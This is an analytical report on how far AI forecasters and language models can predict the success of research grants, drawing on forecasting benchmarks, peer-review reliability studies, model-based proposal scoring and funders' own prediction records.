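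The best individual professionals still have an edge over any one bot. In summer 2026 they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 against the professionals, so a funder can't assume that any product sold as an AI forecaster performs as well as the best ones. According to Metaculus, FutureSearch's bot answered only 51 of the 297 spring questions, but its average score would have placed it in the top five if it had answered enough of them.

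### The market price in the question

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A model could score well by repeating that price or adjusting it slightly. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received.

Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market price. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was harder to beat because it was ten days newer than the price in the instructions. Against the older price, 69 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored better, so a minority may have improved on the price they were given, but Dominus didn't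 test whether those leads could be luck.

The institute also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where coin-flip guesses score 50. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. The score without the price is more relevant to grant forecasts, which have no market price to start from. A proper AI forecaster might do better, though, because it can search for news and these basic models can't.

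Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *AIA Forecaster*. In their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, ten agents research a question independently. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) on 76 ForecastBench market questions.

| Basis of the forecast | Brier score |
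|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with price only | 0.103 |
| Market price, no model | 0.096 |
| Model with search only | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

With good search, the model was more accurate than the market price, which it was not shown, but these questions were fairly easy. On 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology from a heavily traded prediction market, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better). An average of the two that gave the market about two-thirds of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the market price did not reflect.

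Those results come from backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened, using software meant to hide later news from it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, treats backtests as unreliable because later information can leak in. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked such information, and found that removing the suspect cases barely changed the scores. They also ran a live test in which the system did not see market prices. It scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but only 64 questions had resolved, too few to show which was more accurate.

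The Financial Times tested an AI forecaster against the market on US interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the forecaster matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Alur and colleagues warn that access to prices can hide differences in skill that matter in fields where no prices exist. Grants have no market price, and the nearest substitute is the grantmaker's own estimate. The result from the combined forecasts suggests that adding a model's forecast could improve that estimate even if the model were less accurate than the grantmaker. Nobody has shown this for grants, and it would happen only if the model's errors differed from the grantmaker's.

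Language models tend to place their forecasts too close to 50%, so Alur and colleagues push each one towards 0 or 100% by multiplying its log odds by about 1.73. This turns 60% into 67% and 10% into 2%. It improved their Brier score on the ForecastBench questions from 0.114 to 0.108, but it helped less when they fitted the correction on a different set of questions. A funder who applied it to grants without checking that it works there could dismiss a project with a true one-in-ten chance of success because the corrected forecast was only 2%.

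### Forecasts of ten years or more

The benefits of a research grant may take a decade to appear, and much less is known about the accuracy of forecasts that far ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past forecasting exercises for Open Philanthropy and learned very little from them about the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available by 2000 could have meant a universal vaccine or just wide use of several ordinary ones. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with. Even a precise forecast of the US population aged 14 and over was hard to check, because the available sources disagreed.

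The best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' forecasts over periods of 1 to 25 years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy fell towards chance by less than he had expected, although writers often cite Tetlock's work as showing that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. In 2023, after more of the forecasts had come due, Tetlock and colleagues reported that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. Some things are therefore predictable a long way ahead, but it is hard to tell beforehand which ones.

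AI forecasters have no long-range record. The live tests began in mid-2024, so none of their forecasts has run for two and a half years. Backtests can't provide one, because current models' training data already covers the events of the past decade. The forecasts in FutureSearch's grant trial run for 29 months, about as long as the live tests have existed.

### How grant questions differ

The table compares most of the tested questions with the questions a funder would ask about a research grant.

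| | Tested questions | Grant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the answer | Usually days to months | Often one year to several |
| Base rates | Long data series or many similar events | Few comparable projects, with scattered records |
| Public information | News coverage and official statistics | A proposal, a website and perhaps some papers |
| Deciding the answer | A published figure or a clear event | Often a judgement about influence or quality |
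| Existing forecast | Often a market price | None |

Typical FutureEval questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. Reporters follow both companies daily. By contrast, Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy staff wrote their own questions quickly while filling in a grant form, often couldn't state the most important factors precisely, and rarely had clear base rates. But he added that some grants depend on stable long-run trends, which may be easier to predict than elections.

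The shortage of public information may matter most. In the live test by Alur and colleagues, turning off search raised the Brier score from 0.100 to 0.361, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. The result comes from only 64 questions, but it suggests that much of an AI forecaster's accuracy depends on the relevant facts having been published. Often nobody has published such facts about a three-person research group. A web search will find the group's own claims about itself, which are a weaker basis for a forecast than independent reporting.

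The tested questions also include many easy ones. Dominus found that on half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If FutureSearch's 18 forecasts for projects that receive no donation are perfectly calibrated, their expected Brier score is the average of p × (1 − p), which is 0.188. Giving every project the average forecast of 33% would have an expected score of 0.221. So even perfectly calibrated forecasts in the grant trial would score much worse than the roughly 0.11 seen on ForecastBench, and only 0.033 better than giving every project the same forecast.

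Grant forecasts are also conditional, and estimating the effect of funding takes two of them, one assuming the grant is made and one assuming it isn't. Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year before he wrote, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Institute staff are testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the effect.

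The grant questions most like the tested ones ask about a public event that is due within about six months and that an outsider can check without judging anyone's work. Examples are whether a group will release a promised dataset by March, or whether an official body will publish a report it has already announced. In FutureSearch's trial, the question about ControlAI's target of 250 lawmakers comes closest, because the names are public and the campaign has a measurable rate of new signatures. Asking for the number of signatures by mid-2027 would be even closer. A question about whether two safety groups will adopt Demski's theory by the end of 2028 has little in common with the tested ones. ForecastBench and FutureEval give a funder some reason to trust a forecast of the signatures, but very little to trust one about the theory.

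## Predicting which research succeeds

A model that is good at forecasting interest rates and company filings may still judge research plans poorly. Tests in which models predict the results of experiments or score grant proposals give more direct evidence. The natural comparison is with expert reviewers, who recognise weak proposals fairly well but are poor at choosing among good ones and often disagree with one another.

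### What reviewers' scores predict

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds more medical research than any other organisation. Panels of scientists score the applications, and NIH turns the scores into percentiles, so a percentile of 5 puts an application among the best 5%. NIH mostly funds applications in order of percentile, starting with the best, until the money runs out.

Researchers have compared these scores with the later output of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025), grants whose scores were one standard deviation worse than average led to 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer later patents and 19% fewer high-impact papers. The comparison controlled for applicants' publication records, earlier grants and institutions, so the reviewers seem to have noticed something in the proposals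 that a CV would not reveal.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and found the scores much less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse and some of its institutes stop at about 10. Within this group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If you pair a grant from the more-cited half with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score only about 54% of the time. Only grants with scores of 2 or better clearly stood out. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

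Both results can be right because of range restriction. A correlation looks weaker when the data cover only a narrow range of cases, because the differences between them are small compared with the noise. The original analysis included grants with scores worse than 40, which would have no chance of funding today. In the reanalysis, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, while the counts for individual grants typically differed from the prediction by about 600. If the same slope held across the full range, a grant with a score of 5 would collect 384 more citations on average than one with a score of 45, but only 96 more than one with a score of 15, which is about a sixth of the typical error.

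A weak signal can still be useful to a funder who makes many grants. If NIH had chosen only grants with scores of 2 or better, instead of picking at random from the top 20%, the average score would have improved by about 8 points. At 9.6 citations a point, that means nearly 80 more citations per grant, when half of the grants had fewer than 128 in total. Some of that gain may be illusory, though. Fang and colleagues point out that newer grants tended to have better scores and also benefited from a general rise in citations, and well-known scientists may attract both good scores and citations because of their reputation. They suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that the funder then choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities.

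AI safety funders have to screen out weak applications, which is easier, and choose among strong ones, which is harder. The NIH results suggest that reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round could do the first reasonably well, but that choosing 33 projects from the 91 they had endorsed was much closer to guesswork. Neither analysis shows what the rejected applications would have achieved, because both cover only funded grants.

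### How much reviewers agree

Scores predict so little partly because they depend heavily on who does the reviewing. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality. According to UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer scored consistently, but reviewers differed in how harshly they scored the same number of weaknesses.

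This result is extreme, probably partly because of range restriction. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that NIH had funded all of the applications, some immediately and others after revision. The reviewers therefore had no really bad proposals to agree about.

Discussion doesn't necessarily make peer review more reliable. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presented an earlier experiment that measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within each panel, but it was −0.05 between panels. The members of each panel had reached a shared view, but another panel would probably have reached a different one.

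Across a more ordinary mix of applications, reviewers do agree to some extent. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews cancels some of the noise. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

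kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

At the Research Council of Norway, a single reviewer's score had a reliability (r) of 0.23. Averaging three reviewers' scores would raise reliability to 0.47, and averaging eleven would raise it to 0.77. The usual threshold for "good" reliability is 0.75. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the four funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach it, but the funders used three to five on average.

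Finding better reviewers would not fix this disagreement. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of individual reviewers, such as always taking an unusual view. Subject experts disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average level of disagreement. The experts may notice more problems, or funders may send them the most complicated applications.

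Reviewers' agreement also depends on how good the application is. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson's *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of the poorer cases but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. The reviewers' scores were further apart for poorer applications, but both scores usually fell on the same side of the funding line.

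Because reviewers agree so little with each other, a model can fairly easily do as well as one reviewer. The low agreement also limits what we can learn by comparing a model with reviewers, since even a perfect judge of research would match their scores only loosely.

### Predicting which method will win

Experimental results offer a cleaner test because they don't depend on a reviewer's taste. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built such a test from AI conference papers, with partial funding from Open Philanthropy. Each question describes a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The forecaster predicts which method did better on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests).

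Both methods in a pair come from the same paper, because results from different papers may reflect different data or settings. A language model wrote the descriptions without the results. People then checked the descriptions against the papers and corrected or removed faulty ones, which left 1,585 test pairs. At least one method in every pair appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended.

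Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that found and summarised earlier papers. This system chose correctly in 77% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 with the same tool but no fine-tuning scored 51.9%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did little better. Fine-tuning an older model, GPT-3.5, raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so fine-tuning seems to work only if the underlying model is capable and knows about recent research.

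A model might score well on this test just by picking whichever idea looks newer, because researchers usually publish new methods that beat old ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this by comparing pairs in which the newer idea won with pairs in which it lost, and found similar accuracy. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't make the system favour it. The system did somewhat favour complicated and specialised ideas, and its accuracy fell to roughly 61% when the winning idea was simpler or more general. That could matter for grants, because applicants can easily make a proposal sound more specialised.

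Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs across five topics, one of which was alignment. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair. Their majority choice was right 48.9% of the time, while the system was right 64.4% of the time. Taking the best researcher on each topic gave 60.0%, but this overstates human accuracy because those researchers were selected by their results on the same questions.

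The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the experts got 22. With so few pairs, the 95% intervals for true accuracy are wide, from about 50% to 77% for the system and about 35% to 63% for the experts. These intervals overlap, but both sides answered the same questions, so a better test uses only the pairs where one was right and the other was wrong.

The number of pairs that only one side got right depends on how often the system and the experts made the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, the system alone would have been right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 21% of the time. If the system had instead got every pair right that the experts did, plus seven more, that probability would be under 2%. The experiment suggests that the system was better than the experts but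 doesn't establish it. The experts also spent an average of only nine minutes on each pair, far less than a grantmaker would spend on a proposal.

A further test used unpublished ideas, so the model could not have read the results. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat the existing method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). This test is the most similar to a grant decision, but the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the result is also compatible with guessing.

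### When the order changes the answer

Language models sometimes change their choice when the same two ideas appear in the opposite order. Wen and colleagues therefore asked each question in both orders and counted a model as correct only if it picked the winning idea both times. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a forecaster with no knowledge won't necessarily score 50%.

| How a forecaster with no knowledge behaves | Expected score |
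|---|---|
| Always picks the idea that comes first | 0% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% |
| Picks one idea at random and keeps to it in both orders | 50% |

Wen and colleagues may be too harsh in concluding that untuned models do no better than guessing. They treat about 50% as chance, but they also count a model as wrong on any pair where it changes its answer. Suppose GPT-4.1 did so on 20% of the pairs. Its 51.9% accuracy would then come from the other 80%, on which it would have been right about 65% of the time. If a funder tossed a coin for the pairs where the model changed its answer, overall accuracy would be about 62%. The rule also makes the comparison with experts slightly unfair to the system, because Wen and colleagues describe applying it only to models.

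In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) use the same rule but give chance as 25%. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run cheaply, on pairs of methods from public leaderboards for language tasks. It scored 77.1% on 869 test pairs, against 61.1% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. Before fine-tuning, the small model scored between 20% and 25%. On Wen and colleagues' questions it scored 2.7% with its reasoning turned off, much worse than random guessing, which suggests that it nearly always chose an option by its position.

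Fine-tuning therefore taught the small model to ignore the order of each pair and to recognise better methods. The tuned models gave consistent answers on more than 85% of pairs. Some of their lead over GPT-5 may come from that consistency. A user could get part of this benefit from GPT-5 by asking in both orders and treating a changed answer as "don't know".

The 77.1% is also weaker evidence about forecasting than the same figure from Wen and colleagues. Mule and colleagues split methods from the same leaderboards and years between the training and test sets, so the model had already learned what was working in those years. A funder needs predictions about later research. The tuned model's score fell to 45.7% on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results published in 2024 or later. GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Mule and colleagues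 did not sort those pairs by difficulty, so some of the drop may be because the methods in each pair performed more similarly.

Another version of the small model, trained to reason before answering, did best on Wen and colleagues' test set, with 67.5%. But its explanations had become superficial. One reason it gave for preferring an idea was that the idea was "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates. Such explanations would do very little to help a grantmaker decide whether to trust a forecast.

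GPT-5 is the newest general-purpose model in these two studies, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The untuned models a funder could use in December 2026 would therefore probably score higher than those tested. They might no longer need fine-tuning, but we can't tell from these results whether they do.

### Scoring proposals

Besides comparing methods for a fixed goal, a reviewer judging a proposal considers whether the goal is worthwhile and whether the team can reach it. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce such judgements on 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils. The applications were confidential, so the models had to run inside the funder's secure system. This limited the study to small and medium-sized open-weight models, which users can download and run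 themselves.

The best of the six was Google's Gemma 3 27B. Thelwall and colleagues gave it each funder's published criteria, asked for ten scores, varying the instructions slightly, and averaged them. Its scores were too generous and too close together to use directly, so they compared only rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Compared with | Model | Another human |
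|---|---|---|
| One outside reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| One member of the final panel | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model's correlation with outside reviewers' scores was 0.19, close to the human level of 0.24, which is the correlation between two reviewers. Noise in the reviewers' scores lowers both correlations. If each score is a shared professional opinion plus independent noise, each reviewer correlates with the shared opinion at about 0.49, the square root of 0.24. The model's correlation with that opinion would be 0.19 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.39.

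The model looks much worse in the comparison with panel members, but that comparison is unfair. Panel members had read the outside reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement came from having seen the same opinions. They also scored only the applications that had passed the first round, and this narrower range makes their ranking harder for a model to match. The model received only two sections of each application, without the parts on the team, the budget or ethics.

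Thelwall and colleagues also calculate that, if the average human score is correct, the model would pick the better of two proposals 57–61% of the time, only a modest improvement on guessing. They conclude that such a model could replace one outside reviewer or help to find the weakest proposals, but shouldn't replace the panel. The UK funder that supplied the data also paid for the research.

An older set of proposals gave similar results. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, used 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the experts' average scores was 0.33, slightly more than half the correlation between reviewers. Gemma 3 27B achieved this using only the titles and summaries, and did worse when it also read the full proposals. With so few applications, that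 difference could be chance, but it might also mean that the model was responding to the topic and how applicants presented it rather than to the details of the research plan.

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain already uses language models to sort biomedical proposals. According to Sandström and Thelwall, the models pick out the lowest-scoring proposals and two human experts briefly check each one. If both experts also judge a proposal weak, the foundation rejects it without the usual three detailed reviews. This has slightly reduced the number of reviews needed. The design suits the evidence because it uses the models to identify weak proposals, which is where human reviewers also agree most, and the experts can rescue a good proposal that the models scored too low. The experts don't check weak proposals that the models scored too high, but those still go through the full review.

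### Matching earlier funding decisions

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social science research, used a more elaborate system to shortlist proposals from more than 70 short applications a year. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how separate AI agents first review the relevant literature and assess each proposal from an academic and a practical point of view. A final agent then uses all of this background to compare proposals two at a time. After more than a thousand comparisons, the software ranks the proposals with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players.

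The ranking and reports took two days and cost about $200, or less than $3 per application, compared with about $3,000 for the normal first round. In a backtest on more than 200 applications from four years, the AI system was about as good as the usual generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that Stanford Impact Labs eventually funded, though it would have shortlisted somewhat different projects overall.

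The generalist reviewers had an advantage in identifying the funded proposals because they had helped to decide which proposals reached the later rounds, so a proposal they disliked had little chance of receiving money. This makes the AI system's equal performance more impressive. But using funded proposals as the target also means that if the AI system recommended an excellent proposal that the reviewers had wrongly rejected, the backtest would count the recommendation as a mistake.

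The AI agents may also have found out which projects had won. Funders announce their grants, and an agent reviewing the literature on a three-year-old proposal might come across the announcement or the resulting papers. Stanford Impact Labs describes no safeguard against this in the backtest.

A live trial during the 2025–2026 funding round avoided that problem. Staff made their own assessments as usual and saw the AI reports only just before they settled the shortlist. The reports included points that reviewers had missed and helped staff decide on borderline proposals. Staff later used them to find suitable experts and prepare interview questions. This supports using a model as an adviser, although the evidence is the funder's own impression and the projects' results will take years to appear. Stanford Impact Labs still requires people to review every proposal, partly because it can't yet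 tell whether the system's preference for certain fields or methods is a bias or an improvement.

### Forecasting what a field will study

Models can also try to predict the direction of a whole field. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IdeaForecastBench, a test covering 52 topics in machine learning. A model receives the papers on a topic up to a certain date and proposes five research ideas. Another model then checks whether papers from the following three to four months contain those ideas.

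When GPT-4.1 worked from a short summary of recent papers, at least one of its five ideas appeared in a later paper in 76% of cases. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model, reached 95%, but its ideas were much broader, and a broad idea can match many papers. Li and colleagues had a model rate how general each idea was without showing it the later papers. The most specific ideas matched a later paper 21% of the time, and the broadest did so 41% of the time. In an earlier exercise, eight people judged whether papers matched ideas, and they agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

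FutureSearch faced the same difficulty when it wrote questions for its grant trial. An applicant who promises that others will "build on" a line of work is more likely to succeed than one who promises a specific result, even if the research is identical. A funder who compared the two probabilities would reward the vaguer promise.

A forecast that researchers will study an idea could count against funding it. If they are going to pursue the idea anyway, paying another group to do so may add little. A funder looking for neglected work might prefer ideas that the model gives a low probability of being studied, provided there is some other reason to think they are good. The forecast can identify crowded topics, but it can't distinguish a good idea that has been neglected from one that researchers have ignored because it is bad.

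### Five meanings of success

These studies use the word "success" for very different things, and a high score on one of them says little about the others.

| Meaning of success | Evidence | What decides the answer | What a funder still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating another method | Wen and colleagues; Mule and colleagues | Benchmark results | Whether the benchmark measures something important |
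| Agreeing with reviewers | Thelwall and colleagues; Sandström and Thelwall | Human scores | Whether the reviewers were right |
| Agreeing with past decisions | Stanford Impact Labs | The funder's list of grants | Whether rejected projects were better |
| Anticipating the field | Li and colleagues | Later papers | Whether the field is studying the right problems |
| Mattering | Fang and colleagues, using citations as a substitute | Effects over many years | How far citations or uptake reflect those effects |

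The strongest results are for predicting whether one method will beat another, where the answer is clear and thousands of past examples are available for training. The evidence is weakest for predicting whether research will matter, which is what funders care about most. For AI safety research, mattering means making serious harm from AI less likely. Citations measure this poorly. A paper can get hundreds of them because it improves a popular benchmark, while a method that prevents an accident at one company may never appear in a public paper.

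A model that predicts reviewers' scores to some degree may hardly predict citations at all. Gemma's ranking correlated at about 0.26 with the UK reviewers' average scores. Among competitive NIH grants, reviewers' scores correlated at about 0.09 with citations. If those figures applied to the same proposals, and the model's ranking predicted citations only through its overlap with reviewers' scores, its correlation with citations would be 0.26 × 0.09, or about 0.02. A model might do better by detecting things that reviewers miss, but comparing it with reviewers can't show whether it does, because every departure from their scores counts as an error.

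The evidence also applies much better to some kinds of safety research than to others. A proposal to test a new defence against jailbreaks, the tricks that make chatbots break their rules, is much like Wen and colleagues' questions, because there are existing methods to compare it with and benchmarks to measure the result. Abram Demski's theoretical work on trust between AI systems has no comparable methods or benchmarks, and ControlAI's campaign isn't an experiment. To judge those projects, a model would have to rely on their resemblance to past successes or on what reviewers tend to like.

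None of these studies scores forecasts about alignment grants. The nearest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' comparison with experts, which included between 6 and 12 pairs on alignment. With so few, a single pair would change the accuracy on that topic by 8 to 17 percentage points. Alignment in that kind of research also often means training a chatbot to follow instructions and satisfy its users, a narrower problem than the one most safety funders want to solve. FutureSearch's trial covers safety projects, but it forecasts only uptake and has no results yet.

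## What funders already do with forecasts

Two large funders have published records of how well their staff predicted the results of their own grants. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. GiveWell, which researches global health charities and directs donations to them, was doing the same by 2017. These records provide a baseline for judging a language model's forecasts, and can help show whether forecasts change what a funder does.

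### Open Philanthropy's record

Grant investigators at Open Philanthropy could include predictions in the write-up recommending a grant, each with a probability, an event and a date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the example of a 70% chance that a British grantee would have staff in at least two other European countries by January 2018. Once managers approved the grant, the predictions went into a database. The investigator later marked each one true or false, often while considering whether to renew the grant.

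By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. Investigators had scored 743 of those as either true (382) or false (361).

The investigators' forecasts were well calibrated except near the ends of the range, where they were too confident. In the lowest group, the average forecast was 6%, but 12% of the events happened. Events with a forecast of 70–80% happened slightly less than 70% of the time. Of the events with a forecast above 90%, only slightly more than half happened. That group contains only eight predictions, but if each event had a 95% chance of happening, the chance of three or more not happening would be less than 1%. Language models tend to be underconfident, so a correction designed for the investigators would make the models' forecasts worse, and vice versa.

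The average Brier score was 0.217. About half the events happened, so answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), a set of workshop slides, splits the score into three parts:

miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217.

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall rate. Miscalibration added 0.004 to the investigators' score, so perfect calibration would have improved it only slightly, from 0.217 to 0.213. Discrimination, which Prieto calls resolution, was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25.

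A forecaster would get the same 0.037 by sorting events into two equal piles, one in which 69% happen and another in which 31% do. If the events were 100 proposals and a funder could afford 50, choosing the better pile would yield about 35 successes, compared with 25 from choosing at random. But the record doesn't show that investigators can choose between projects this well, because the score covers predictions of every kind, and most write-ups contained several. Someone who knew nothing about the grantees, but knew that promised hires usually happen and promised policy changes usually don't, might score just as well.

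Calibration alone helps with planning. A well-calibrated funder who gives each of 20 grants a 30% chance of success can expect about six to succeed and budget for six renewals, but can't tell which six.

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's internal guide to forecasting, suggested a reason for the weak discrimination. People can become well calibrated by thinking about the limits of their own knowledge, but telling cases apart requires research on each one, and investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. An AI forecaster could do that research, but judging by FutureSearch's own numbers, the improvement may not be large. Even if its forecasts for projects without a donation were perfectly calibrated, their expected advantage over giving every project the same forecast would be only 0.033, the same as the investigators' advantage over the 50% rule. This comparison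 is rough because the questions differ.

One reason for recording predictions was to become more accurate, but Prieto's slides show no visible improvement over time.

Surprisingly, longer forecasts were about as accurate as shorter ones. About half of all the predictions looked no more than two years ahead, and 13% looked at least four years ahead. Prieto suggests that investigators, who chose their own questions, may have avoided long-range ones that looked hopeless to predict. Recording also began only in 2016, and a four-year prediction had to be made by March 2018 to come due by March 2022, so the scored set probably contains few of them. A funder who asks the same long-range question about every applicant can't rely on this result, because the forecaster can't skip the hard cases.

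The record has other weaknesses, most of which Prieto points out. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and might unintentionally interpret an ambiguous result generously. The scored predictions are not a random sample, because they leave out 487 that were overdue, mainly on grants that might still be renewed, and another 115 that investigators had marked as not assessed. If those 602 forecasts were no better than always saying 50%, the overall score would be 0.232, and nearly half the advantage would disappear. Only about 2% of the predictions described something going wrong, so there is little evidence on whether investigators can foresee a particular problem.

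As in the NIH studies, the database covers only approved grants, which is the most serious gap for a funder choosing among proposals. Even with a perfect record of this kind, a funder could not tell whether the investigators had picked the right projects, or whether the successes would have happened without the money.

No second review of this kind appears to have followed. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) announced that Open Philanthropy had made forecasting one of its grant programmes, and that his team would also run the organisation's internal forecasting and occasionally publish what it learned. The programme has since closed, but Coefficient Giving says on its Forecasting Fund web page that it still uses forecasting internally.

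### GiveWell's forecasts

GiveWell publishes its forecasts on the page for each grant. GiveWell (2017) said it did this to record the predictions already implicit in its decisions, so that staff could check them later. Its decisions depend much more on estimates of cost-effectiveness than on these forecasts. GiveWell expresses cost-effectiveness as a multiple of the good done by giving poor people cash, so a programme rated "8x" is estimated to do eight times as much good per dollar as giving cash.

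GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviewed 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. The pattern resembled Open Philanthropy's. Events that staff thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than forecast (25% of the time in a group with an average forecast of 17%), and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. GiveWell called its forecasting score reasonable but did not report it, and said it still had a lot of work to do to make forecasting useful to its researchers. Staff and grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. Some forecasts couldn't be scored on time because they were about an analysis that GiveWell had not finished.

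One of those was attached to a grant of up to $64.7 million, which GiveWell recommended in January 2022 and Open Philanthropy funded. It paid the nonprofit Evidence Action to install and maintain chlorine dispensers beside rural water points in Kenya, Malawi and Uganda. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program* lists three forecasts:

| Forecast | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
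| Estimated cost-effectiveness is at least 6x to 8x in April 2023 | 60% | Could not be resolved; GiveWell had not updated the estimate |
| GiveWell finds further countries that could use over $30M a year by December 2022 | 70% | No |
| GiveWell finds further countries that could use over $60M a year by December 2023 | 70% | No |

The two misses reveal little about the forecaster's skill, since they concern nearly the same event. They also did little to show how the programme was going, so GiveWell needed new measurements. A separate GiveWell-funded study in Kenya happened to overlap with the dispenser programme and found much less chlorine in use than Evidence Action's routine monitoring had. Evidence Action then ran a follow-up study in 69 villages, comparing its usual survey with an independent census of every household. GiveWell's *Lookback*, published in September 2025, reduced the estimate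 for the whole grant from 7x to 5x. The results looked worse by June 2026, when staff said in GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that the number of people chlorinating their water was about a third of the original estimate. GiveWell decided not to renew its support in Malawi and Uganda.

A forecast based on ordinary milestones would have missed this failure. Evidence Action installed about 24,000 new dispensers, as planned. From its own monitoring, it reported a chlorination rate of 56%, against a projected 55%, so a forecast that relied on the grantee's figures would have resolved as a success. Many AI safety milestones would have the same weakness.

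A forecast about the funder's own behaviour can mislead in a similar way. GiveWell (2017) gave No Lean Season, a programme of loans for seasonal migration in Bangladesh, a 65% chance of being one of its top charities at the end of that year. It was, but GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status* explains that a new trial then produced disappointing results, and the programme lost its place a year later. The forecast correctly predicted GiveWell's opinion, which turned out to be too favourable. Open Philanthropy's investigators made similar predictions, such as an 80% chance that they would want to renew a grant.

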